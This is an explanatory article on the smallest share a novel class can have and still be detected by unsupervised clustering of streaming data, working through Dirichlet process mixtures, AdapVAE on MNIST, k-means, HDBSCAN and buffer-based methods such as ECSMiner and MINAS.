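# How small a new class can unsupervised clustering detect?

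## What does it mean for a clustering model to detect a new class?

Clustering sorts data into groups of similar items when the groups aren't known in advance. In the textbook version, the whole dataset is in memory and the algorithm can pass over it as many times as it needs. But a lot of real data, such as network traffic and card payments, arrives continuously and mostly without labels, and occasionally includes something new, such as a new form of attack or fraud. A clustering model should then create a new group, but sometimes it assigns the new items to an existing group instead, and nothing in its output looks wrong. Whether it detects the new class depends partly on how common that class is, since a thousand unusual items are harder to miss than ten.

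In *Streaming Adaptive Nonparametric Variational Autoencoder*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a clustering system called AdapVAE and test it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained the system on 10,000 unlabeled images of the digits 0 to 4, then fed it another 10,000 images, now including fives, in ten batches of 1,000. In the case where 100 of the new images are fives, the other 9,900 are divided evenly among the old digits, 1,980 each. The model has a group for each of the old digits but none for 5, and it receives no signal that it needs one.

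Gaudreault (2026), in *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, defines a stream as a continuous, ordered and possibly endless sequence of examples. No computer can store all of an endless stream, so Zhao and colleagues hold only one batch in memory at a time. The algorithm may go over that batch repeatedly, but discards it when the next one arrives, keeping only summary statistics and whatever the model has learned.

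Before clustering, an encoder (a neural network) turns each image's 784 brightness values into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding. This step is useful because shifting a five two pixels to the left changes many of its brightness values, though any reader would call it the same digit. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to images that are similar in the ways that matter. The clustering model then assigns each embedding to an existing group or starts a new one.

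A known class is a kind of input that the model had already grouped before the part of the stream under study, here the digits 0 to 4. A novel class is a kind that the model has not yet learned and that has many examples resembling one another, here the fives. It stops being novel once the model has a group for it. An image's class is what it shows, while its cluster is the group the model assigns it to. Only the researchers can compare the two, because they withhold the true labels from the model and use them for scoring.

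How far the fives lie from everything else matters as well. Separation is the distance between the novel class and the nearest known class, in units of the spread within a class:

separation = distance between the two centres ÷ spread within a class

If the centre of the fives lies 6 units from the centre of the nearest known digit and each digit has a spread (standard deviation) of 2, the separation is 3. For two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, a boundary halfway between them would leave about 7% of each class on the wrong side. At a separation of 1, it would leave about 31%. Separation is a property of the embeddings, so how different two digits look to a person doesn't reliably show how well separated they are. In one test, Zhao and colleagues found that AdapVAE grouped some fours with the nines and some fives with the eights.

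### Share and count

The novel class's share is the fraction of examples in a stated window of the stream that belong to it, and its count is the number of its examples in that window. The share depends on the window chosen. For example, a hundred fives are 1% of 10,000 images, but if they all arrived in one batch of 1,000, they would be 10% of that batch and 0% of the other nine. If a random shuffle spreads them out, each batch gets about ten, usually between four and sixteen, and the model never has all hundred in memory together. AdapVAE also splits every batch in half before it starts fitting, which leaves about five fives in each half.

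The same number of examples can also make up very different shares of the data. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) used artificial streams in chunks of 200 examples. A novel class that makes up 5% of such a chunk has ten examples, as many as the fives have at 1% of a batch of 1,000. A model's rule for opening a group determines whether it responds to the count or the share, and the rules in use differ on this.

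When the examples of a new class are few and arrive far apart, they look like noise. Gaudreault calls this problem concept scarcity, and notes that someone attacking a network or committing fraud could spread out their activity on purpose. In his review of the field, he found no method designed to solve this problem.

### Where the fives can end up

There are four outcomes worth telling apart. The table uses made-up numbers for the hundred fives.

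| Outcome | Fives in the groups for 0 to 4 | Fives in new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 100 | 0 |
| Partly found | 40 | 60, in one group |
| Cleanly found | 3 | 97, in one group |
| Split | 4 | 58 in one group, 38 in another |

In a missed detection, the existing clusters absorb the fives and no new cluster forms. In a split detection, the model finds the fives but divides them among two or more new clusters. The cutoff between "partly" and "cleanly" is a convention, and a run can be both partial and split. Recall and precision describe a run more exactly. Recall is the fraction of the fives that are in the new cluster, and precision is the fraction of the new cluster that is fives.

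All four outcomes occur in practice. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues fed AdapVAE two new digits at a time, with 10,000 images per pair, and averaged the results over five runs. AdapVAE put 99.62% of the fours in one new cluster that held very little else. Of the fives, which were paired with the fours, 77.45% went into their own cluster and the other 22.55% went into clusters belonging to the digits 0 to 4. The ones were split across three clusters, which held roughly 50%, 37% and 10% of them. AdapVAE missed a much smaller class, opening no cluster for fives when they made up 1% of the stream.

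In the paired test, two digits made up all 10,000 images, so there were thousands of fives, yet more than a fifth of them ended up in the wrong cluster. How well a model detects a novel class evidently depends on more than the class's share of the data.

Missing a new class is also more harmful than splitting it, because a missed class leaves no separate cluster for a person to inspect. When AdapVAE splits a digit, it tends to do so by handwriting style, with upright examples in one cluster and slanted examples in another, and a person who looks at the clusters can merge them in seconds. Gaudreault treats some splitting as normal, since a single novel class usually produces several new groups, and asks only that a good algorithm keep the number down.

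A model can also make the opposite error and form a new cluster when no new class has arrived. The table leaves this error out because it doesn't involve the fives. When Zhao and colleagues gave AdapVAE all ten digits together, it found between 11 and 15 clusters, and usually one of them was a mix of unclear handwriting from every digit. One therefore has to check what is in a new cluster before calling it a detection.

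### Outliers, rejected inputs and drift

Several related tasks sound much like this one, and their names are easy to confuse. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is a long survey written largely to clarify these terms.

Outlier detection picks out individual examples that don't fit. In the version Yang and colleagues describe, the method is given all the observations, treats the majority as normal and marks whatever deviates. A badly smudged 3 is an outlier, and so is a photograph of a cat mixed in with the digits by mistake. Neither is the start of a class, and even a hundred different smudges wouldn't be one, because they don't resemble each other the way the fives do.

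In open-set recognition, a classifier must label examples of known classes correctly and reject everything else as unknown. A typical benchmark in the survey trains a model on six of the ten digits and treats the other four as unknown. If those four are 6, 7, 8 and 9, a perfect open-set recogniser would put them all in a single "unknown" category, which is all the task requires. He, Liu and Han (2025) write in *Category Discovery* that such methods "stop short of grouping them".

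In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) distinguish a "novelty detector", which decides whether an input is known or unknown, from "novelty discovery", which groups similar unknown inputs. They want the system to keep unknown inputs until there are enough to form a cluster worth learning. A system that instead created a class for every strange input as soon as it appeared would be unlikely to miss the fives, but it would also create one for each smudge.

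Gaudreault's definition of novelty detection in streams requires an algorithm to tell whether an example lies outside the distribution of the known classes, and whether a set of such examples forms a cohesive group. He concedes that nobody has formally defined "cohesive" and that the word is open to interpretation. Every method therefore needs a formula, or a setting that somebody picks, to determine how many examples make a group and how alike they must be. That choice largely determines how small a class the method can find.

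Drift is a change in a class that the model already knows. Suppose people start writing their fours with an open top instead of a closed one. The embeddings of the fours move, and the model should move the existing group with them. In practice, drift and a new class can be hard to tell apart. Gaudreault notes that a known class that has moved far enough can pass for a novel one, and Komorniczak treats the arrival of a novel class as a special case of drift, because it too changes the overall distribution of the inputs. OLINDDA, an early method, explicitly chooses between the two. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), it stores unfamiliar examples temporarily and clusters them from time to time, then either merges each resulting cluster with a similar known one or adds it as new.

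The large literature on category discovery shares this goal, but its problem is easier because its methods can use labels for the known classes to learn which differences matter. In the version closest to a stream, on-the-fly category discovery, unlabelled inputs arrive one at a time, but *Learning through Creation* (2026) still assumes a labelled set of known classes for training. AdapVAE has no labels, so results from the labelled setting don't carry over directly.

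### Why a group is worth more than a flag

A system that only flags strange images and leaves the rest of the work to people works badly when the new class makes up 1% of the images, because most of the flags would be false. Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the threshold of their novelty detectors so that 95% of the examples from known classes pass as known. In the running example, a detector with that threshold would falsely flag 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495. Even if it also caught all 100 fives, only about one in six of the 595 flagged images would be a five. At a share of 20%, the same detector would flag 400 familiar images and up to 2,000 fives, so most of the flagged images would be fives.

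A cluster that holds the fives and little else saves most of that sorting. Someone can look at a few of its members, or at the single typical image that AdapVAE can generate from the cluster's centre, see that they are fives, and label them all at once. The model can then assign later fives to the cluster instead of treating them as unusual. He and colleagues give the example of botanists who sort some new specimens into known species and find that others belong together as an undescribed species, which is a much stronger result than a list of specimens that merely look odd.

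All this assumes that the cluster forms. Each of the four outcomes has some chance of happening to the fives, and the question is how those chances change as their share goes up, and what else affects them. Komorniczak varied share and separation independently in the artificial streams, with novel classes at 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in the drift-detection runs and five levels of separation. Komorniczak expected a larger value of either to make the task easier, and few people would doubt that. But we still need to know at what values the chances change, and whether a class at 1% is impossible to detect or only difficult.

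A useful answer would give the smallest detectable share, which is the lowest share at which a given model forms a new cluster with a stated probability, such as nine runs out of ten, under stated conditions. Those conditions must include the window length, the separation of the class, and the model's rule for forming a new cluster. If the smallest detectable share were 2% for fives in batches of 1,000, it could still be different in batches of 200, where 2% is four images.

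## How does a Bayesian mixture model decide to open a new cluster?

AdapVAE's rule for opening a cluster comes from a Dirichlet process mixture, a probability model in which the number of clusters can grow with the data. An ordinary mixture model treats data as coming from a set number of bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre, a spread and a weight, which is the fraction of the data that the cluster produces. Someone has to choose that number beforehand, which is awkward if new classes may appear later. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many clusters in principle, almost all with tiny weights, and any finite dataset uses only a few of them. *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (2026) uses this kind of model for streaming data because the same updating procedure can change the weights of existing clusters and add new ones.

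A Bayesian mixture model starts with a prior, which gives every possible grouping a probability before any data arrive. It multiplies each grouping's prior probability by how well that grouping fits the data, then rescales the results to get the posterior. A grouping with an extra cluster usually fits better but has a lower prior probability. Its posterior probability is higher when the better fit outweighs the lower prior.

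### Stick-breaking and the seating rule

One way to define the weights is to imagine breaking a stick of length 1. The first piece is the weight of cluster 1. A random fraction of what remains is the weight of cluster 2, and so on forever:

weight of cluster k = v_k × (1 − v_1) × (1 − v_2) × … × (1 − v_(k−1))

Here v_k is the fraction of the remaining stick broken off at step k. These fractions are random, with an average of 1/(1 + α), where α is a positive number called the concentration parameter. If α is 1, each break removes half of the remaining stick on average, so the average weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If α is 9, each break removes a tenth on average, which leaves more for later clusters.

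An equivalent rule, the Chinese restaurant process, describes customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty one with probability proportional to α. With examples as customers and clusters as tables, after N examples:

probability of joining cluster k = n_k ÷ (N + α)

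probability of opening a new cluster = α ÷ (N + α)

where n_k is the size of cluster k. With α = 1 and 10,000 examples already seated, the next one has a prior chance of 1 in 10,001 of opening a cluster.

These probabilities don't depend on what the example looks like. The model accounts for that by multiplying each one by the cluster's density at the example's embedding, which is high near the cluster's centre and falls with distance. A new cluster has no centre yet, so its density is an average over all the centres the prior allows. That average is low everywhere, and a new cluster is the most probable choice only where the existing clusters' densities are much lower still.

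### The price of a new cluster

Multiplying the seating probabilities for a whole dataset gives the prior probability of a complete grouping. It depends only on the sizes of the clusters, and a cluster of size a contributes a factor of α × (a − 1)!. Suppose m fives sit in a known cluster that has n members in total. Moving them to a cluster of their own multiplies the prior probability of the grouping by

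α × (m − 1)! × (n − m − 1)! ÷ (n − 1)!

This is a very small number, so it's easier to work with its logarithm. Dividing (n − 1)! by (n − m − 1)! leaves a product of m numbers, all close to n if m is much smaller than n, and the log of that product is about m ln n. By Stirling's approximation, the log of (m − 1)! is about m ln m − m. With α = 1, the move therefore lowers the log of the prior probability by about

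m × (ln(n/m) + 1)

or ln(n/m) + 1 per example. This is the price of the new cluster, and better fit has to repay it.

To see how far away the fives must lie, suppose the embeddings have one dimension and every cluster has a standard deviation of 1. If the fives are centred d standard deviations from the known cluster's centre, giving them their own cluster raises the log-density by about d²/2 per example. Because the new centre is unknown, there is also a one-time penalty, shared across the m examples in the new cluster. This penalty is ½ ln(1 + 100m) if the prior on cluster centres has a standard deviation of 10. A separate cluster is as probable as a merged one when d²/2 equals the penalty for opening a cluster plus the penalty for the unknown centre, both per example. The table applies this to a known cluster with 10,000 members.

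| Examples moved | Price per example | Charge per example | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 2.31 | 4.8 spreads |
| 10 | 7.93 | 0.35 | 4.1 spreads |
| 100 | 5.61 | 0.05 | 3.4 spreads |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 0.01 | 2.6 spreads |

The penalties are calculated from the exact factorials. The approximation is close for 100 examples (5.61) and 1,000 examples (3.30), but it is too high by 1 for a single example.

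Having a thousand times as many examples of the novel class cuts the required distance by less than half, because n/m is the inverse of the class's share of the cluster, and the share enters only through a logarithm. Each tenfold increase in share lowers the penalty per example by about 2.3. Once the share is fixed, the number of examples hardly matters. Ten fives in a cluster of 1,000 need a distance of 3.5 spreads, and a hundred in a cluster of 10,000 need 3.4.

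The calculation makes several simplifications. It keeps the known cluster's centre fixed, although a single cluster could shift slightly towards the fives and fit them better. Allowing for that raises the last figure in the table from 2.6 to 2.7. Extra dimensions matter more, because the model has to learn the new centre in each of them. With ten dimensions instead of one, and the same prior in each, a single example would have to lie 8.1 spreads away and a hundred examples only 3.5, so the number of examples does matter when it is very small.

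The calculation's most generous assumption is that all the fives move together, as though they were already labeled. It also compares only two groupings, whereas a full Bayesian analysis adds up the probabilities of all possible groupings. These distances show how the rule behaves and aren't predictions for AdapVAE.

The seating rule also makes partial detections likely. Even if the hundred fives at 3.4 spreads get their own cluster, the model gives the old cluster 99 times as much weight. This moves the boundary between the two clusters to about 3.05 spreads from the old centre, well past the halfway point, so about 36 of the hundred fives stay in the old cluster.

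### Deciding one example at a time

Some systems must assign each example to a cluster as it arrives and can't reassign it later. An example must therefore lie far enough out to open a cluster by itself, however many fives follow. In the one-dimensional case above, that distance is 4.8 spreads. If the fives are centred at 3.4, about 8% of them lie that far out by chance. A hundred fives would include about eight such examples, but ten might include none, so a new cluster is more likely to open when there are more fives. Even then, the new cluster starts with a weight of 1 against thousands for the old one, so most fives would continue to join the old cluster.

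*DP-BOA* (Gu, Teng and He, 2026) applies the seating rule in this way to on-the-fly category discovery, where the known classes have labels. Its fixed encoder turns each image into an embedding of 768 numbers. For each new image, the system compares α times the density under a new cluster with n_k times the density under each existing cluster k. It assigns the image to the cluster with the largest value, then updates that cluster. A cluster's density is broad when it has few members and narrows as it gains more. Without these updates, accuracy on the novel classes of CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, fell from 51.6% to 27.0%.

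They set α to 10⁻⁹, which adds about 20.7 to the penalty for opening any cluster. In the one-dimensional example, this would increase the break-even distance for a single example from 4.8 spreads to 8.1. For a hundred examples moved together, the distance would barely change, because they share one penalty. The choice of α mostly had little effect, even though the system decides one example at a time. As α went from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹², accuracy on the novel bird species stayed between 51.4% and 52.9%, while accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds fell from 61.1% to 54.7%. A likely reason for the generally small effect is that, with 768 dimensions, the log-densities of competing clusters often differ by far more than 13.8, which is how much the penalty changes over this range of α.

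Removing both α and the cluster sizes from the comparison lowered novel-class accuracy by between 1.8 and 5.3 percentage points on the three datasets tested. The seating rule therefore helped, but much less than the updates did. On CUB, the known classes start with only about 15 labelled images each, so cluster size adds just 2.7 to the log-likelihood advantage a new cluster needs over an existing one. None of these tests shows how the rule would treat a rare class competing with clusters of thousands.

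A model can also make one decision for a whole dataset. *Lifelong Infinite Mixture Model Based on Knowledge-Driven Dirichlet Process* (Ye and Bors, 2021) replaces the cluster sizes in the seating rule with a measure of similarity between the new data and what each part of the model has already learned. It averages the resulting probabilities over a random group of examples, then assigns the entire dataset to an old component or a new one. This works if each dataset is new as a whole. A class that made up 1% of a dataset would contribute only about 1% of the average, so it could hardly change the decision.

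*Variational Inference for Semiparametric Bayesian Novelty Detection in Large Datasets* (Benedetti, Boniardi and colleagues, 2022) changes the prior instead. The model has labels for the known classes and gives the "novel" category its own weight. Within that category, a separate Dirichlet process mixture sorts the examples into clusters. Every novel example, whatever its kind, adds to the category's weight, so a rare class can benefit from arriving with a common one that has already made "novel" more probable.

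### How AdapVAE processes a batch

AdapVAE learns its embeddings and clusters at the same time. It uses a variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into an image. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible, so AdapVAE maximises a substitute score, the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-probability of the data under the model. The score rises when the decoder reproduces the images well and the clusters fit the embeddings, and falls when the model departs from its prior without improving the fit enough to compensate.

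Zhao and colleagues start the model with a single cluster. For each batch, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It generates some images from the current model and adds them to the batch.
2. It splits the batch into smaller parts and, for each one, trains the encoder and decoder while holding the clusters fixed.
3. It encodes the images, holds the networks fixed and refits the clusters, using the posterior from earlier batches as the new prior.
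4. It proposes extra clusters and tries to merge similar ones, repeating the refit until the score stops improving.
5. It saves a summary of each cluster.

The generated images in step 1 keep the networks from forgetting earlier classes. When Zhao and colleagues left them out and trained AdapVAE on twos and threes after zeros and ones, the decoder turned the centres of the old clusters into images of twos and threes. Adding generated images slightly reduces a new class's share of the data, because they can only show what the model has already learned. In the test with two new digits at a time, the algorithm generated 100 images for every 500 real ones, so a class that made up 1% of the real images would be about 0.8% of the total.

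The summaries in step 5 are, for each cluster, the number of examples, the sum of their embeddings and the sum of the squared embeddings. The number of examples can be fractional because an example may belong partly to several clusters. These totals are enough to calculate a cluster's centre and spread, and they can be added across batches.

This order of steps may make the fives harder to separate from other digits. The encoder's training score is higher when embeddings lie near the centres of their assigned clusters. Until the fives have their own cluster, they are assigned to other digits' clusters, so training may pull them towards those digits. The need to reproduce the images works against this pull, since the decoder can't draw a five from the embedding of a three.

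### Birth and merge moves

Refitting the existing clusters doesn't create new ones, and even a few hundred images have too many possible groupings to try them all. AdapVAE therefore uses birth moves, which propose extra clusters, and merge moves, which join two clusters. Zhao and colleagues took the method from Hughes and Sudderth, who designed it in 2013 for data that an algorithm can process repeatedly.

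A birth move starts from one existing cluster, say the one for threes. The algorithm goes through the batch part by part and caches every example with a probability above 0.1 of belonging to that cluster. This threshold is low enough to include examples that fit the cluster poorly, as long as they don't clearly belong elsewhere. The algorithm then fits a separate mixture of ten clusters to the cached examples for a limited number of rounds, adds the ten clusters to the main model and refits everything.

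Most of the ten clusters are usually unnecessary, and merge moves remove them. The algorithm looks for pairs of clusters that would fit their examples about as well if joined, and keeps a merge if it improves the overall score. This reverses the calculation for opening a cluster. If a cluster of fives lies closer to the threes than the break-even distance, joining the two loses less in fit than it gains in prior probability, so the algorithm puts the fives back in with the threes.

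A new class can be missed at either stage. The birth move has to propose a cluster that contains the fives, and that cluster has to survive the merges. Zhao and colleagues note that a small part of a stream may contain too few examples to suggest a good new cluster, even if the whole stream would support one. At a share of 1%, a batch has ten or so fives and 198 images of each known digit. If all ten fives were in the cluster for threes, they would make up about 5% of its cached examples, compared with 1% of the batch. But the ten proposed clusters have to cover the whole cache, and they may fit different styles of threes instead of the fives. If the ten fives were spread evenly over the five known clusters, each cache would contain only two.

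Caching lets the algorithm combine the fives from both halves of a batch, but not recover fives from earlier batches, because their embeddings are already part of the old clusters' totals.

A new class must also be farther from the known clusters to justify its own cluster in a small batch, if the saved totals count in full. After training on 10,000 images of five digits, each known cluster has about 2,000 examples. Half a batch adds about five fives. By the one-dimensional calculation, those five would have to lie 3.9 spreads from the known cluster to justify a new one. If all hundred fives in the stream were available at once, along with all the new images of the known digit, the distance would be 3.1. A class between those distances would therefore justify a new cluster over the whole stream but not in any one half-batch.

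In 2021 the same group published a successor called DBULL (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Deep Bayesian Unsupervised Lifelong Learning*). It keeps the alternating fit, the generated images, the saved totals and the birth moves, including the 0.1 threshold and the ten extra clusters, but it restricts merging. DBULL can merge two newly proposed clusters, or a new one with an old one, but never two old ones. This protects what the model learned earlier, since a mistaken merge of two old clusters would be hard to undo once their images are gone.

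It also makes splits permanent. If DBULL splits a digit into three clusters and they still exist when the next dataset arrives, they become old and can no longer merge. Zhao and colleagues report that DBULL split the digit 1 into three clusters at the start of a test with five pairs of digits, and finished with 12 clusters for the ten digits.

### Can the number of clusters be trusted?

Dirichlet process mixtures can produce too few clusters, but they also tend to produce too many. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) studied what happens when researchers use such a model to count groups. They were motivated by a dataset of 216 impalas from two subspecies, which biologists wanted to use to infer the number of distinct populations. In their simulations with four true groups, the model often produced four large clusters and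 a few tiny extra ones.

If the data come from a fixed number of groups, the posterior probability of that number in a Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed α doesn't approach 1, even as the dataset grows. This has been proved for many common kinds of cluster, including bell-shaped ones. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) separates the theorem's conditions into one about the prior over groupings, which every Dirichlet process meets, and one about the data and how well a single cluster can describe them.

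The prior probability of a one-member cluster helps to explain the result. With α = 1, moving one particular example out of a cluster of n into its own cluster divides the prior probability by about n. But any of the n examples could be moved, so the groupings with one stray example together have about as much prior probability as the correct grouping, however large n is. In the one-dimensional example with 10,000 examples from a single class, each of these groupings is improbable, but together they typically have about 0.3 times the posterior probability of the correct one.

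Miller and Harrison attribute the problem to misuse of the model, not a defect in it. Dirichlet process mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, and a few tiny clusters hardly affect that estimate. The theorem doesn't show that large clusters are spurious or that the model will miss a rare class. It also doesn't apply directly to AdapVAE and DBULL, because it concerns the exact posterior, while they approximate the posterior and merge clusters as they go. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed number of groups. If new kinds of input keep arriving indefinitely, a model that expects more clusters as the data grow may be the right one.

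The result is still a reason for caution about small clusters in novel class detection, since a few fives and a few stray threes can produce clusters of the same size.

Researchers often delete or merge the tiny clusters. Miller and Harrison say this might give a reliable count, but they leave the question open. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that very small clusters among the novel examples can be interpreted as outliers. *Online Clustering of Seafloor Imagery for Interpretation during Long-Term AUV Operations* (2025), which applies a Dirichlet process mixture to images from underwater vehicles, treats merging as essential to stop the number of clusters from exploding. Its method merges nearby clusters if the merged cluster still matches the distribution of the original data. All these remedies can erase a rare class along with the false clusters. With a cutoff of 20 members, for example,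 ten fives in a batch would disappear even if the model had grouped them perfectly.

Another response is to drop the Dirichlet process and put a prior directly on the number of groups. As *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) explains, Nobile showed in 1994 that the posterior of such a model does converge to the true number, provided that the clusters have a continuous distribution and that different mixtures can be told apart. The guarantee also requires the clusters to have the shape the model assumes. Miller and Harrison expect the estimates to degrade badly when that assumption is wrong, as it nearly always is with real data. For example, upright and slanted 1s may well form two separate bell-shaped clusters in the embeddings, and a model that counted them correctly would then report two groups for a single digit.

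## How do methods with fixed thresholds decide?

A Dirichlet process mixture adds a new cluster when the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty that depends on the class's share. Many other methods use a preset number, such as the number of clusters or how many unfamiliar examples must accumulate before they count as a class. These rules are cruder, but simple arithmetic often gives a good idea of the smallest class they can find.

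### K-means and clusters of equal size

K-means is probably the best-known clustering algorithm. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes. Each step lowers the squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between the examples and their centres.

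Since k is fixed, k-means can't add a cluster when a new class arrives. The fives can get their own cluster only if there is a spare centre and no other position for it lowers the squared error more. The main alternative is using the spare centre to split a large known class in half.

Suppose a known class has n examples and a spread of 1 in every direction. In a bell curve, the average of each half lies about 0.80 from the middle. Giving each half its own centre therefore lowers the squared error by 0.80², or about 0.64, per example:

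saving from halving the large class ≈ 0.64 × n

Now suppose that m fives lie at a separation of d. While they share the large class's centre, each adds about d² to the squared error because of that distance. A centre of their own removes it:

saving from isolating the fives ≈ m × d²

With 9,900 examples in the large class, splitting it in half lowers the k-means objective by about 6,300. At a separation of 4, isolating the fives lowers it more only if there are more than about 394 of them. At a separation of 8, about 99 are enough. Isolating a hundred fives, or 1% of the data, would require a separation of nearly 8, compared with 3.4 in the one-dimensional calculation for the Dirichlet process. The k-means result depends on the ratio of m to n, so a dataset ten times as large with the same share of fives would require the same separation.

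These figures are too low because they assume that the cut through the large class ignores the fives. K-means can fit the data better by cutting across the line that joins the two classes, which groups the fives with the nearer part of the large class. With 394 fives at a separation of 4, the best such cut passes less than half a spread from the large class's centre, so the "new" cluster contains all the fives and about 3,200 familiar images. At a separation of 8, allowing for such cuts raises the required number of fives from 99 to about 130.

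A new class gets its own centre more easily when the known data form several smaller classes instead of one big one. In the running example, each known digit has 1,980 images, so splitting one in half reduces the squared error by about 1,260. Giving a centre to 79 fives at a separation of 4 would reduce it by more. But this requires k to be 6, and somebody who knew to set it to 6 would already know that there was a new class. If k is 5, the fives can get a centre only if two known digits share one. For two digits whose centres lie 4 spreads apart, sharing adds about 15,800 to the squared error, and a hundred fives would have to be more than 12 spreads away to make up for it.

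Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, studied how the true sizes of clusters affect k-means. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *External validation measures for K-means clustering*, use the term "uniform effect" for the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size on highly imbalanced data. Fuzzy c-means, a relative of k-means in which an example can belong partly to several clusters, has the same tendency. *Exploring the uniform effect of FCM clustering* traces it to the quantity the algorithm minimises, and proposes a check based on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. The coefficient is 0.98 for true classes of 9,900 and 100, and 0 for two equal halves. A much lower coefficient for the algorithm's clusters than for the true classes is a warning sign, but matching values don't prove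 that the clusters are right. The check also needs the true class sizes, which are unknown in an unlabelled stream.

### The minimum size in density clustering

K-means ignores whether there is empty space between two groups, while density clustering looks for crowded regions surrounded by sparser ones. HDBSCAN, a widely used density clustering algorithm, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but it does need a minimum cluster size.

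HDBSCAN first measures how crowded each example's surroundings are, using the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. It then links examples, treating two as close only if they are near each other and both lie in crowded surroundings. As it gradually shortens the longest link it allows, groups break apart. It records a piece that breaks off as a possible cluster if the piece has at least the minimum number of members, and otherwise counts those members as noise. Finally, it keeps the clusters that lasted over a wide range of link lengths.

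HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is therefore an explicit lower limit. It defaults to 5 in the scikit-learn library, so ten fives in a batch of 1,000 could form a cluster. With the minimum set to 15, they couldn't, however well separated they were. Because the limit is a count, the same 1% share in a batch of 10,000 would give 100 fives and easily exceed it. When there are too few fives, HDBSCAN can leave them as noise, where somebody may notice them, whereas k-means always assigns them to a cluster.

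A class large enough to clear the floor can still be missed. If the fives are as spread out as the threes but 20 times rarer, neighbouring fives are farther apart than neighbouring threes, by a factor of about 4.5 in two dimensions and 1.35 in ten. The fives therefore link together only at longer distances, and if the gap to the next digit is narrow, they may already be linked to that digit at those distances.

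### Four ways to use a buffer

Methods designed for streams usually keep a buffer, a temporary store for examples that fit the current clusters poorly. They assign other examples to a cluster immediately. The methods differ in which examples they put in the buffer and in what must accumulate there before they create a new cluster.

| Method | What enters the buffer | What a new group needs |
|---|---|---|
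| ECSMiner | Examples outside the boundaries of all six classifiers | More than 50 examples that lie closer to each other than to any known class |
| MINAS | Examples outside the radius of the nearest cluster | 2,000 examples in the buffer, then a compact cluster of at least 20 |
| CURL | Examples with a log-likelihood below −200 | A set number of examples in the buffer |
| True Open-World Learner | Examples that the novelty detector calls unknown | A cluster of at least 20 that passes a test for mixed contents |

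Like AdapVAE, CURL learns without labels. The other three start from labelled examples of the known classes, and ECSMiner keeps receiving delayed labels.

**ECSMiner.** Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, train a new classifier on every 2,000 labelled examples and keep the best six. Each classifier summarises its training data as about 50 spheres. An example that lies outside every sphere of all six classifiers is an outlier and goes into the buffer. ECSMiner then gives each outlier a score:

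score = (distance to the nearest known class − distance to other outliers) ÷ the larger of the two

Each distance is an average over the q nearest examples of that kind, where q is 50. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the outlier is closer to other outliers than to any known class. ECSMiner detects a novel class when more than q outliers have positive scores under all six classifiers. An earlier version, MineClass, required this for only a majority of the classifiers (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009, *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*).

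A small count makes the fives harder to detect in two ways, because q also sets the number of neighbours used in the score. Say a five lies 6 units from the nearest known class and 2 units from other fives. With plenty of fives in the buffer, its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.67. If the buffer has only 30 fives, 21 of its 50 nearest outliers must be something else. If those lie 10 units away, the average distance to the 50 neighbours rises to 5.4 and the score falls to 0.11.

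To save time, ECSMiner runs k-means on the buffer and scores whole clusters. It makes about one cluster for every 40 outliers, so a few dozen fives may share a cluster with unrelated outliers.

ECSMiner must also classify every example within 400 further arrivals. An outlier can stay in the buffer as evidence for up to 2,000 arrivals, but the system will have assigned it to a known class by the 400-arrival limit. If the fives make up 4% of the stream and 80% of them reach the buffer, collecting 50 fives takes about 1,560 arrivals. By then, only about 13 of them would still be unclassified. The next classifier eventually corrects this by learning the fives from labelled examples, however few there are, but that isn't possible in an unlabelled stream.

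*MINAS* (de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, 2015) describes each known class with 100 small clusters. If an example lies outside the radius of the cluster with the nearest centre, it goes into a short-term memory. Once the memory holds 2,000 examples, MINAS divides them into 100 clusters and tests each one. To pass, a cluster must have at least 20 members (the memory size divided by 100). It must also be compact, meaning that the spread of its members is smaller than the distance from its centre to the nearest existing cluster.

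Examples from clusters that fail stay in memory for another attempt. A cluster that passes may still belong to a known class that has drifted, so MINAS compares the new cluster's distance from the nearest existing cluster with a threshold, normally 1.1 times that existing cluster's spread. MINAS treats the new cluster as an extension of the known class if the distance is below the threshold, and as a new class if it is above.

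The minimum of 20 can be hard to meet because it is also the average size of the 100 clusters. If MINAS divides 60 fives among four clusters of 15, all four fail. Reaching the test is harder still. Every 4,000 arrivals, MINAS removes examples that are more than 4,000 arrivals old, so the memory never spans more than 8,000 arrivals. MINAS can gather 2,000 unfamiliar examples in that span only if at least a quarter of the stream looks unfamiliar. If 80% of the fives and 5% of the known digits look unfamiliar, the fives would have to make up about 27% of the stream before MINAS looked for a new class. A looser boundary, drift or the arrival of another new class could fill the memory sooner, which would make the fives easier to detect.

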